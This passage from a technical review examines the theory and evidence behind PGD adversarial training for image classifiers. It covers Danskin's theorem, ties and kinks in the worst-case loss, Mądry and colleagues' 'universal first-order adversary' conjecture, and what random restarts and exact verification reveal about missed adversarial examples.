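| PGD, rescaled gradient | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

Rescaling the gradient in ordinary training, without attacking the model, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%. This is gradient masking, and once the attack gets around it, DDi's accuracy is within a percentage point of ordinary training's. Under three other attacks, DDi kept an advantage of at most about three points. Raina and colleagues tested only text, so the faster early gains on CIFAR-10 may have another cause.

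### How often ties matter

Exact ties are rare. Danskin's theorem also implies that φ is locally Lipschitz, so its slopes are bounded near any given θ. Such a function is differentiable almost everywhere, and wherever φ is differentiable, all inner maximizers have the same weight gradient. The corollary therefore holds at almost every θ, and for randomly drawn weights it fails with probability zero.

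A near-tie can still do the same damage as a tie, because training takes steps of finite size. Suppose the loss at A exceeds the loss at B by 0.001, so that A is the unique maximizer and the gradient (1, 0) is correct. A step of size η lowers the loss at A by η and raises the loss at B by 2η. The worst-case loss falls only until η reaches about 0.00033, where the two losses are equal, and beyond 0.0005 it is higher than at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises it by 0.199.

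Training also tends to produce near-ties. Lowering the largest loss brings it closer to the second largest, and the best weights often lie exactly where two losses meet, as with |θ|. Real images have many candidates for such ties. In measurements from Cevher's lecture, attacks from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses.

### Kinks and merely local maxima

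Mądry and colleagues discuss two assumptions that their networks violate. One is that the loss is continuously differentiable, which fails because ReLU and max-pooling units give it kinks, points where its gradient jumps. They argue that the kinks make up a set of measure zero, so training will never land exactly on one. As with ties, this argument covers the gradient at a point but not a step that crosses a kink.

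A more general version of the theorem allows some kinks. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, state it using the subdifferential, which at a kink is a set of slopes instead of a single gradient. For |θ| at zero, the set is every number from −1 to 1. Under their conditions, the subdifferential of φ is the convex hull of the subdifferentials at all the maximizers. One exact maximizer is therefore enough to compute an element of it, called a subgradient, but a subgradient needn't be a descent direction.

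One of the conditions, Clarke regularity, excludes kinks where the slope drops, such as the one in −max(θ, 0) at zero. A ReLU unit that lowers the loss when it switches on can create this kind of kink, so even the general version of the theorem doesn't fully cover ordinary ReLU networks.

Using the theorem this way also assumes that the attack finds a global maximizer, but PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to a smaller set S′ inside S, chosen so that the local maximum is the largest value in S′. If S′ is small enough to contain only one maximizer, this also removes the problem of ties. The update then lowers the worst-case loss for an attacker restricted to S′.

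But the real attacker can use all of S. Suppose the attack finds A, with a loss of 1.0, and misses B, with a loss of 1.2. A step of 0.1 against the gradient at A lowers the loss there to 0.9 but raises the worst-case loss, at B, to 1.4. The trainer measures only the loss at A, so the step looks like an improvement. S′ also changes with each picture, each attack run and each set of weights, so successive updates don't lower any fixed objective.

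Mądry and colleagues add that if the local maximum is a true adversarial example, the update lowers the loss on that example. This is true, but it doesn't require Danskin's theorem, because a small enough gradient step lowers the loss at the point where the trainer computed the gradient, whether or not that point is a maximum.

Liang and colleagues give an example in which a poor attack stops training. The network has one weight θ, one ReLU unit and squared loss, and its only training example has input 0 and target 0. The attacker can move the input to any x′ between −1 and 1, so the loss is max(θx′, 0)². At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. At x′ = 0, the loss and its gradients with respect to x′ and θ are all zero. A gradient-based attack that starts at the original input therefore stays there, and θ never changes, although θ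 = 0 would reduce the worst-case loss to zero.

Random starts would repair this example, because half of them begin at a positive x′ and climb to the maximum at 1.

### Rougher loss surfaces at larger budgets

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied what the maximization does to the loss as a function of the weights. They assume that the weight gradient changes at a rate of at most L_θθ as the weights change and at most L_θx as the input changes. For ordinary training, this means that nearby weights have similar gradients. For the worst-case loss, they prove only that

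‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx

The last term doesn't shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂. An arbitrarily small weight change can move the maximizer from one side of the box to the other, a distance of 2ε, and the gradient then jumps.

They illustrate this with one weight, the input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The worst input is 1 + ε if θ is positive and 1 − ε if θ is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 at θ = 0. With ε = 0.6, the slope goes from 0.2 to 0.8, and lowering θ still reduces the worst-case loss. With ε = 1.2, it goes from −0.1 to 1.1, so θ = 0 is now the minimum and the best classifier ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to any linear classifier with three or more classes when ε is large enough.

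The constant L_θx also bounds the error that an inexact attack causes in the weight gradient. If PGD stops at a distance r from the true maximizer, the error is at most L_θx · r, so stopping slightly short of the maximizer causes only a small error. But if PGD stops at a different local maximum, r can be as large as 2ε even when the two losses are almost equal, so a small gap in loss does not guarantee an accurate gradient.

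Liu and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and the network was slower to leave its starting region. In the last 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave larger gradients, which suggests that the weights were still fluctuating, whereas the gradient in ordinary training was almost zero by the end. The curvature of the loss in its steepest directions also grew with the budget.

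To connect the curvature with jumps in the maximizer, they moved a trained network's weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the perturbations PGD found at the two points. The perturbations were very similar when the weights moved along a random direction, but differed much more along the direction of greatest curvature.

Their remedy is to start training with a budget of zero and raise it gradually. For ResNet-18, the error rate under the strongest of several attacks fell from 57.3% with a constant budget to 55.7% with a linear increase. For a LeNet on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a gradual increase lowered it from 19.6% to 16.8%. A VGG network on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. The gains are modest but require no extra computation.

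### Why single-maximizer updates can still work

An update that raises the worst-case loss can still be useful if the attack adapts to the new weights. In a linear version of the earlier example, the loss is θ₁ at A and −2θ₁ + θ₂ at B. The weights start at (0, 0), where the two losses are equal, and each update takes a step of 0.1 against the gradient at whichever point currently has the higher loss.

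The first update uses A and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.2. The attack then returns B, and the second update lowers the loss to 0.1. Over ten updates, the trainer uses A seven times and B three times, and the weights end at (−0.1, −0.3), where both losses are −0.1. One step of size 1 against the shortest vector, (0.1, 0.3), reaches the same point. The ten updates together give A and B the same 0.7 and 0.3 weighting as this single correct descent step, but the worst-case loss does not fall below its starting value until the tenth update.

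This is how subgradient methods work in general. If φ is convex, a small enough step against any subgradient brings the weights closer to every point where φ is lower, even if the step raises φ. With learning rates that shrink slowly enough, the best loss found so far converges to the minimum. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and the argument needs true maximizers, so it supports PGD training only by analogy. Mianjy and Arora proved a convergence theorem for two-layer networks that does not rely on this analogy, but it applies only to linearly separable data.

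For deep networks, the remaining support comes from experiments. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they conclude that they were solving the original min-max problem. But this is only the loss that the training attack finds, and it can fall while the network stays easy to fool, as can happen with FGSM training. A better test is to attack the trained network with a stronger attack than the one used in training. Under 20 steps of PGD, their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 3.5% of test images after ordinary training and 45.8% after training with seven-step PGD.

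## The claim that PGD is a universal first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that if an attacker uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, "it will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". This is why they call PGD a universal first-order adversary. No theorem guarantees that PGD comes close to the worst change in S on ordinary deep networks.

The conjecture compares PGD with other attacks, not with the true maximum of the loss. In the same passage, Mądry and colleagues say that their experiments don't rule out isolated maxima with a much larger loss. They claim only that first-order methods would have trouble finding such maxima, because many random restarts never found one.

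The conjecture does not quantify "significantly" or limit the attacker's computation, and it needs such a limit. An attacker with unlimited queries to the network would never do worse than PGD. With 256 grey levels and ε = 0.3, each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit has at least 77 permitted values, so the box contains more than 10^1,400 images. An attacker could compute the loss of every image and keep the one with the highest loss, which would find the maximum, however isolated, using only loss values. Nobody can do this, so the conjecture only makes sense for attackers limited to a realistic number of gradient computations.

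### From restarts to a guarantee

The argument for training on PGD has four premises:

1. PGD ends at similar loss values when it starts from many random points around the same picture.
2. Other first-order methods will end at about the same values.
3. A network trained to resist PGD therefore resists every first-order attack.
4. First-order attacks are the ones that matter in practice.

Mądry and colleagues observed similar loss values across up to 100,000 PGD restarts per image, but they inferred that the same would hold for other first-order methods. A restart changes the starting point but keeps the loss function, step size and update rule, so the restarts show only where PGD goes from random points. In a box with hundreds of dimensions, the region from which PGD climbs to a better maximum may be so small that no random start lands in it. A method that moves differently, or chooses its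 starting points, might still reach that maximum.

The claim about trained networks is also an inference, with some experimental support. The PGD-trained networks withstood the other attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried about as well as they withstood PGD, or better. In the 2017 preprint, they present this as further evidence for the conjecture, but in the version published in 2018 they say that it "validated" the hypothesis. That is too strong, because a few attacks can't establish a claim about all first-order attacks. Several of the attacks were also weaker than PGD by design. FGSM takes a single step, and the transferred attacks used perturbations computed on a different network.

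The premise about practice is a judgment. Mądry and colleagues argue that machine learning solves most of its optimization problems with first-order methods, so first-order attacks are "in some sense, universal for the current practice of deep learning". But people train networks with gradients because a network can have millions of weights. An attacker chooses only 784 numbers for an MNIST digit, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and may be able to use slower methods, including exact solvers.

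The premise is more convincing for attackers with less access to the network. The published version notes that an attacker who sees only the network's outputs can estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing each input value slightly in turn and recording how much the loss changes. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this takes 3,073 evaluations per gradient, which is slow but produces roughly the information PGD uses.

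Mądry and colleagues conclude from these premises that a network trained to resist PGD will resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". They see this as a path to models with guaranteed robustness.

### Four readings of the claim

"PGD is universal" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would refute each of them.

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
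|---|---|---|
| Worst case | PGD finds about the largest loss in S | A point in S with a much larger loss, found by any means |
| Same loss | No first-order method gets a much higher value of the loss that PGD maximizes | A first-order method that does |
| Any loss | No first-order attack causes many more errors than PGD, whatever it maximizes | A first-order attack that finds many errors PGD missed |
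| Known attacks | PGD-trained networks withstand the attacks people have tried | An existing attack that breaks them |

The conjecture's wording best fits the same-loss reading, since it refers to gradients of "the loss function" and the maxima they lead to. But Mądry and colleagues also suggest that robustness against PGD yields robustness against all first-order adversaries, which requires the any-loss reading. They don't claim the worst-case reading, because they express a reservation about isolated maxima.

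The same-loss reading can hold for an input where the worst-case reading fails. Suppose the attacker can change the input by any t between −0.1 and 0.1, and the loss rises steadily to 0.5 at t = 0.1, except in a spike a millionth of the interval wide, where it reaches 3. The spike affects neither the loss nor its gradient anywhere else. PGD and any other first-order method that checks a few thousand points will end at 0.5, far below the maximum of 3, unless one of those points happens to fall in the spike.

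The same-loss reading can fail without changing the number of errors. Suppose PGD raises the cross-entropy on a picture to 3 and another optimizer raises it to 5. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.30 always means an error, so the network already misclassifies PGD's version of the picture. If all of the other optimizer's gains are of this kind, it maximizes the loss much better than PGD but finds the same errors.

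PGD can also maximize its loss perfectly and still miss an error, as in the earlier three-class example. An attack that follows the gradient of the margin can find that error. This attack is first-order because it uses only gradients with respect to the input, but it maximizes a different quantity. Its success would therefore count against the any-loss reading but not the same-loss reading. The same is true of an attack that targets a particular wrong class. In a small example from Mądry and colleagues' results, with 40 steps and one start on MNIST, their targeted attack caused about 50 more errors than PGD in 10,000 images.

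Two later attacks on the MNIST networks that Mądry's group trained with PGD test these readings. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) perturbs many images at once and changes the objective so that it also increases as the perturbed images, as a group, move away from the original distribution. A single run reduced accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with about 92.5% for a single run of PGD. This is evidence against the any-loss reading, at least for single runs.

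Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, kept cross-entropy and changed only the step. PGD moves every pixel by the same amount, while their version moves pixels with larger gradients further. The lowest accuracy in five runs fell from 92.56% to 92.17%, a drop of 39 images in 10,000. This is only indirect evidence about the same-loss reading, because Liu and Tsang report errors, not the loss values reached. It is also unclear whether 39 images would be a "significant" improvement, since Mądry and colleagues set no threshold.

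The claim still held after both papers if it is read as covering only known attacks. PGD with 50 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 89.49%, and the strongest attack that Liu and Tsang tried reduced it to 88.32% with 100 restarts. The network was therefore slightly less robust than PGD had indicated, but nobody had broken it.

### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues compare their first-order attacker to the polynomially bounded attacker in cryptography. An attacker with unlimited time can break any cipher that protects long messages with a short key by trying every key. Cryptographers therefore require only that no attacker can break the cipher in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. Similarly, the conjecture allows for adversarial examples as long as realistic attackers can't find them.

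Cryptographers limit the attacker's time and allow any algorithm, while Mądry and colleagues limit the kind of information the attacker uses. They chose this limit because the computational complexity of many machine learning problems is poorly understood. However, this limit can exclude attacks that need little compute. Suppose a classifier begins by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays at its starting point. An attacker who reads the code can compute gradients without the rounding, then test the resulting images on the real classifier. This takes about as much compute as PGD.

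Cryptographic guarantees also depend on a hardness assumption and a reduction, and the PGD conjecture has neither. A hardness assumption is the belief that no efficient algorithm can solve a particular problem, such as inverting a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A reduction is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme efficiently could also solve that problem efficiently, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. The evidence for the PGD conjecture covers only attacks that people have tried, and someone could find a much better gradient attack without contradicting any well-studied belief about computation.

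Cryptographers can also lengthen the key until an attacker's chance of success is negligible, but adversarial training has no comparable parameter. Even after PGD training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than half of the test images when PGD perturbs them.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, show what a real cryptographic version requires by defining robustness through a game. A challenger trains a classifier on random samples, draws a fresh input, and gives the attacker that input and query access to the classifier. The attacker wins by returning a slightly changed input that the classifier misclassifies. The classifier is computationally robust if no polynomial-time attacker wins much more often than some base rate.

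They then build a task with this property from any task whose classifier is accurate but easy to fool when an attacker changes a few entries of the input:

1. Each input comes with a short digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key.
2. The new classifier checks the signature. If it is invalid, the classifier rejects the input, and otherwise it returns the old classifier's answer.
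3. An attacker who changes the original part of the input needs a new valid signature, and forging one is infeasible in polynomial time if one-way functions exist. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature.
4. Each input also carries its own public key, in an error-correcting code. Replacing the key with one the attacker controls would take more changes than the budget allows.

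The signature provides all the protection, since the old classifier is as easy to fool as before. Garg and colleagues also construct a two-label task where the classifier can't reject inputs. Polynomial-time attackers almost never fool this classifier, while attackers with unlimited computation make it err about half the time.

They also prove a converse. Suppose that unlimited attackers fool a classifier noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers do, on data that an efficient program can generate. Then an efficient program can also generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution which no efficient algorithm can find. This kind of security therefore always depends on a hard problem, even if no one has identified it. Resistance to first-order attacks alone does not imply that such a problem exists, because an efficient attack of another type may succeed. Garg and colleagues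 leave open whether image classifiers can be more robust against polynomial-time attackers than against unlimited ones.

### Universal perturbations

"Universal" has another meaning in this literature. A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools a network on many different pictures. An attacker might produce one by putting a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which changes every picture in the same way. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, write the risk from such a perturbation as

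universal adversarial risk = max_{δ∈S} E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here the attacker chooses one δ for all pictures, and the loss is averaged over them. In the training objective ρ(θ), which Mummadi and colleagues call the adversarial risk, the maximum is inside the average. Suppose there are two pictures and two permitted changes, A and B. Change A causes a loss of 2 on the first picture and 0 on the second, and B does the reverse. The adversarial risk is 2, because the attacker can use A on one picture and B on the other. The universal risk is 1, because the attacker must use the same change on both.

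The universal risk can't exceed the adversarial risk, since an attacker who may choose a different δ for each picture may also choose the same one every time. A low adversarial risk therefore limits the damage from universal perturbations, but the reverse isn't true.

Mummadi and colleagues use "universal adversary" to mean an algorithm that searches for one δ shared across pictures, and they build one by running PGD on the average loss over many pictures. Mądry and colleagues call PGD universal in the sense that it stands in for all first-order attacks, and their PGD computes a separate δ for every picture.

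### How later papers restated the claim

Some later papers state the claim as cautiously as the original did. *AuxBlocks* (2019) reports that Mądry and colleagues "conjectured" PGD to be the strongest attack using local first-order information, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) says that the similar loss values "suggest" this.

Other papers state the conjecture as an established result. Zheng and colleagues write that Mądry and colleagues "suggest" PGD is universal, but elsewhere they write that recent work "has shown" this and refer to "the fact that" it is. Liu and Tsang write that PGD "is shown to be the universal first-order adversary" and take this to mean that a PGD-trained network is robust to any first-order attack. Both papers present a first-order attack that does better than PGD. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) says that models robust to PGD should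 be robust to all attacks that use first-order information, which is the any-loss reading.

Writers sometimes drop the restriction to first-order attacks too. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls PGD "the strongest white-box attack to date" (a white-box attacker knows everything about the network) and adds that few people are still looking for strong attacks. But Croce and Hein had published a stronger combination of attacks three years earlier.

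It has also become common to claim that PGD finds the worst-case perturbation, a reading that the original reservation excludes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is "capable of finding the worst-case perturbation". *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) says that PGD closely approximates the worst case with about 40 steps of about 2/255 each. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, takes the restarts as a sign that PGD "reliably approximates the worst-case adversarial perturbation", though only within the first-order threat model. Readers who accept the claim without that restriction may mistake accuracy under PGD for the true robust accuracy, when it is only an upper bound.

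Mądry and colleagues are partly responsible for this reading. The published version of their paper describes PGD as "reliably producing examples of (near) maximal loss" two pages before the reservation about isolated maxima.

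## What random restarts show about the local maxima

Mądry and colleagues based their conjecture about first-order attacks on an experiment with random restarts. They ran PGD on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images from many random starting points in the box around each image, then compared the final losses. If PGD often got stuck at poor local maxima, some runs on an image should end at a much lower loss than others.

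Madry et al. first ran PGD on an image from 20 random starting points and plotted the cross-entropy loss after every step. The loss levelled off after a few steps in each run, and the curves lay close together, especially on CIFAR-10. They then chose five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising, using both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks. In every case the final losses formed a narrow histogram without outliers, centred much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

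### How far apart the maxima are

Mądry and colleagues checked whether the runs had all ended at the same point, which would explain why their losses agreed. They measured the distance and the angle between every pair of end points. The distances were close to the expected distance between two random points in the box, and the angles were close to 90°.

In both distance and angle, two PGD runs on the same image had no more in common than two random perturbations. The squared difference between two random values between −ε and ε averages 2ε²/3, so two random points in a box with n pixel values are about ε·√(2n/3) apart. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this distance is 1.4, while opposite corners of the box are 3.5 apart (ignoring the limits on brightness). Unrelated directions are normally close to perpendicular when there are many dimensions. With 784 pixels, the angle between two random perturbations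 is usually within 4° of a right angle.

Two PGD runs could end far apart even if they agree on every pixel that affects the loss, because a pixel with no effect has zero gradient and stays at its random starting value. Distance alone therefore doesn't prove that the maxima are different. The loss between the end points is better evidence. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss was highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle, so the runs had not stopped on one flat plateau. Even in the middle, the loss was much higher than at a random point in the box.

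The loss along these lines was convex, so it curved upwards like a bowl. Such a curve has no peak between its ends, so PGD must have stopped at the ends because the box kept it from going further. The earlier one-input example has this shape, with a local maximum at each end of the interval and a dip between them.

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum even on a linear classifier. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a one-dimensional input and three classes. Each wrong class's lead over the true class is a linear function of the input, one rising and the other falling. The margin is the larger of the two leads, so its graph is a V with a local maximum at each end of the allowed interval. Only one wrong class can overtake the true class within the budget, and it does so toward one end. Half of the random starts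 climb to the other end, where the classifier is still correct, so two starts find the error with probability 75%. When Gowal and colleagues drew a million linear classifiers at random, two starts succeeded in 96.16% of the three-class cases where an error was available.

Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image, and the correlation with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. An attack that uses only this gradient, as FGSM does, therefore moves away from some of the local maxima.

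### Accuracy keeps falling with more starts

If every start led to the same outcome on every image, one start would be enough. The accuracy of the PGD-trained MNIST network shows that it isn't:

| PGD on MNIST | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Using 20 starts instead of one exposed 280 more errors in 10,000 images when each run had 40 steps, and 250 more when each had 100. Lengthening the runs from 40 to 100 steps exposed 140 more errors with one start and 110 more with 20. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on a loss by Carlini and Wagner that is closely related to the margin, but changing the loss didn't help, and accuracy was 94.0% after 40 steps from one start.

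For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" varied only the number of steps. Twenty steps reduced accuracy to 45.8%, and the paper reports that no other settings lowered it significantly further. Thirty steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced accuracy to 46.8%.

Restarts matter on MNIST even though the final losses are so concentrated. The length of the runs explains part of this, because the runs behind the histograms continued until the loss stopped rising, whereas 40 steps are too few to cross the box. But 100 steps are enough, and the extra starts exposed almost as many errors with 100 steps as with 40.

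Of the 9,180 images that the network still classified correctly after one 100-step run of PGD, 2.7% were misclassified in at least one of the next 19 random restarts. The network classified the other 97.3% correctly in all 20 runs, as one would expect from the histograms.

The losses may still have been close together on the images where the runs disagreed. With two classes, one run might end at a loss of 0.67, just below the error threshold of 0.693, and another at 0.72, just above it. Both runs fall into the same narrow peak on a histogram whose axis covers several units, but only the second found an adversarial example. With ten classes, two runs can end at the same loss with different outcomes if that loss is between 0.69 and 2.30.

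The width of the histogram therefore matters less than its position. If the losses vary by 0.05, every run fails when they are centered on 0.1 and succeeds when they are centered on 5. When they are centered on 0.7, whether a run succeeds depends on its starting point.

### What 100,000 starts can miss

If PGD reaches a particular maximum from a fraction p of random starts, then n independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, 20 starts all miss it with probability 0.82, so the 20-start figures above probably leave out many errors of this kind.

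If PGD reaches a maximum from 3 in 100,000 random starts, then 100,000 starts have a 5% chance of missing it. For the ten images that Mądry and colleagues examined, this is strong evidence that PGD doesn't reach a better maximum than those found from more than 3 in 100,000 uniform starts.

In a box with hundreds of dimensions, it is easy to imagine a maximum that PGD reaches from only a tiny fraction of starting points. Suppose PGD reaches it only if ten particular pixels all start in the correct half of their ranges. Each random start then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and PGD would reach the maximum about 98 times in 100,000 starts. If 20 pixels have to start in the correct half, the chance falls to about one in a million, and PGD would miss the maximum in all 100,000 starts with probability 91%. Restarts can't show whether such maxima exist, though exact solvers have since settled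 the question for some networks.

The small number of images is a bigger weakness than the number of starts. If PGD behaves badly on 3% of images, roughly the share on which the extra starts changed the outcome, a sample of five has only a 14% chance of including at least one such image. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 100 images.

With the same 500,000 runs per network, Mądry and colleagues could have made 1,000 starts on each of 500 images. They could then have reliably found only maxima reached from at least 0.3% of starts, but they would have expected about 15 of the badly behaved images in the sample. The design they actually used gives detailed knowledge of a typical image. Robust accuracy is computed over all images, so a failure on 3% of them matters even if the typical image is well behaved.

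### Why random starts give similar outputs

The arithmetic relies on many random starts exploring the box well. They do in pixel space, where two random starts are far apart, but the network's scores at those starts can be almost identical.

The reason is the same cancellation that makes random noise a weak attack. If a linear score changes at the same rate m, up or down, for each of n pixel values, the worst perturbation changes it by ε·m·n, but a typical uniform start changes it by only ε·m·√(n/3). The typical change is 1/√(3n) of the worst-case change, which is 1/96, or about 1%, for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Only about one start in a million reaches 5% of the worst-case change in a given direction.

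In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) drew starting points uniformly at random around an image and measured the distance between a robust CIFAR-10 network's scores at each pair of points. The mean distance was 0.38. Two steps of PGD raised it only to 0.43, whereas two steps designed to push the scores in random directions raised it to 6.41.

If all the starts have nearly the same scores, the wrong classes rank in nearly the same order at each, and PGD is likely to move toward the same class every time. The restarts then agree because they repeat much the same search. With 20 uniform restarts, Tashiro and colleagues measured an accuracy of 46.06% on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, and three trials differed by only about 0.02 points. Starts with diverse scores lowered the accuracy to 44.45% with the same amount of computation, so the uniform restarts had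 consistently missed errors on at least 1.6% of the images.

### Restarts on other networks

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, used up to 10,000 restarts on 1,000 images at a time, which is closer to the design the arithmetic supports. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, tested restarts on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group. The table covers only networks trained with PGD.

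| Tested by | Dataset and budget | Steps | One start | Several starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% (20) |
| Mosbach and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 200 | 92.7% | 88.0% (10,000) |
| Chiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.21% (10) |
| Mosbach and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 400 | 7.6% | 6.7% (100) |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | 400 | 19.5% | 16.3% (100) |

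On CIFAR-10, restarts add little, and longer runs can replace them. Chiang and colleagues got 45.29% from a single run of 100 steps, almost the same as from ten runs of 20 steps, with half as many steps in total. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' observation that the loss curves were most tightly clustered on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, by contrast, 47 of the 1,000 images in Mosbach and colleagues' test failed only after restarts, although each run already had 200 large steps. On the MNIST network from Mądry's group, Chiang and colleagues found that going from 100 to 500 steps lowered accuracy only from 92.52% to 91.91%. Gowal and colleagues lowered it to 88.21% with ordinary PGD after tuning its settings. According to Tashiro and colleagues, that attack used 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each. Some of the drop comes from the tuning. But 50 restarts had already lowered this network's accuracy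 to 89.49%, so the much larger attack exposed only about 130 more errors.

Step size also affects what a restart can achieve. Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST network had 95.2% accuracy under the usual 40 steps of 0.01 from one start, and 92.7% under 200 steps of about 0.2. Steps this large can move a pixel across the box in three or four iterations.

Mosbach and colleagues found much worse behaviour in networks trained with two defences that take less computation and don't use adversarial examples in training. Logit squeezing penalizes large class scores, and clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the scores of different training images.

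| MNIST network | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For the network with clean logit pairing, they plotted the final losses of 10,000 restarts on single images, as Mądry and colleagues had done. On some images, only rare starts led to a loss above 2.30, which guarantees an error when there are ten classes. Whether final losses concentrate therefore depends on the network and the image, so anyone who relies on concentration for a new network has to measure it on that network.

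Restarts still matter on larger images. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports a test of APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on 700 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 network classifies correctly. The budget limits the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one. One run fooled the network on 88.71% of the photographs. Keeping the highest-loss result of five runs raised this to 92.43%.

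The same test proves that the attack still missed some adversarial examples. In a second condition, no pixel value could change by more than 64/255. This limit only rules out some changes, so a perfect attack could never do better with it. But APGD did, fooling the network on 92.71% of the photographs with one run and 94.43% with the best of five. After five runs, the attack without the limit had failed on 53 photographs, but the attack with the limit had found adversarial examples for 18 of them, so at least 18 of the failures were misses. Some of these misses may be due to the selection rule, since the result with the highest cross-entropy doesn't always fool the network.

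In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) report widely varying results from repeated local searches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and conclude that the problem has many local optima. This is weak evidence about PGD because their search uses no gradients. It brightens randomly chosen pixels until the network errs, then shrinks the changes one pixel at a time. Even on a linear score, such a search would end at different points depending on which pixels it picked. They also tested ordinarily trained networks, on which almost any gradient attack succeeds.

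### What the path of an attack reveals

If a smooth loss curve that soon levels off, like those of Mądry and colleagues, meant that PGD had solved the inner maximization problem, a single run could replace thousands of restarts as a check. In 2026, Durgule tested whether such curves can indicate robustness, using small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale images of clothing. One network was trained normally, and two were trained with PGD at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each network, Durgule tracked one 20-step attack on each of 3,000 correctly classified images.

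At an attack budget of 0.1, the two PGD-trained networks had similar mean loss curves, with final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. But at a budget of 0.2, one network kept 8.35% accuracy and the other 68.24%. Durgule concludes from this that loss curves don't reliably distinguish robust networks from weak ones.

But the comparison mixes two budgets. At 0.1, where Durgule measured the curves, the two networks have accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves. The experiment shows that a loss curve at one budget can't predict robustness at a larger one, but not that networks with very different robustness have similar curves at the same budget.

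Durgule also measured how well the gradients at successive steps align, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. At the first step, the mean alignment was 0.758 for the network PGD-trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one PGD-trained at 0.2, although the abstract describes the two networks' patterns as similar. The network trained at 0.2 had less stable gradients but was more robust at the larger budget, so steady gradients are not a sign of robustness either.

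The study covers one dataset and one small architecture. It records only one start per image, so it can't show whether other starts would have reached higher losses. The curves levelled off before the twentieth step, as they did for Mądry and colleagues, but a run stuck at a poor local maximum also levels off, as PGD from the original input does in the one-input example.

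## Adversarial examples that exact verification finds and PGD misses

Exact verification either finds an adversarial example in the box around a picture or proves that the box has none. Random restarts can't show whether the box contains an adversarial example that PGD never reaches. If researchers run both PGD and an exact solver on the same network, each picture where only the exact solver finds an adversarial example is an error that PGD missed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) was the first paper to compute the exact robust accuracy of MNIST classifiers in the L-infinity box, and it compared the results with PGD.

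### From a ReLU network to a mixed-integer program

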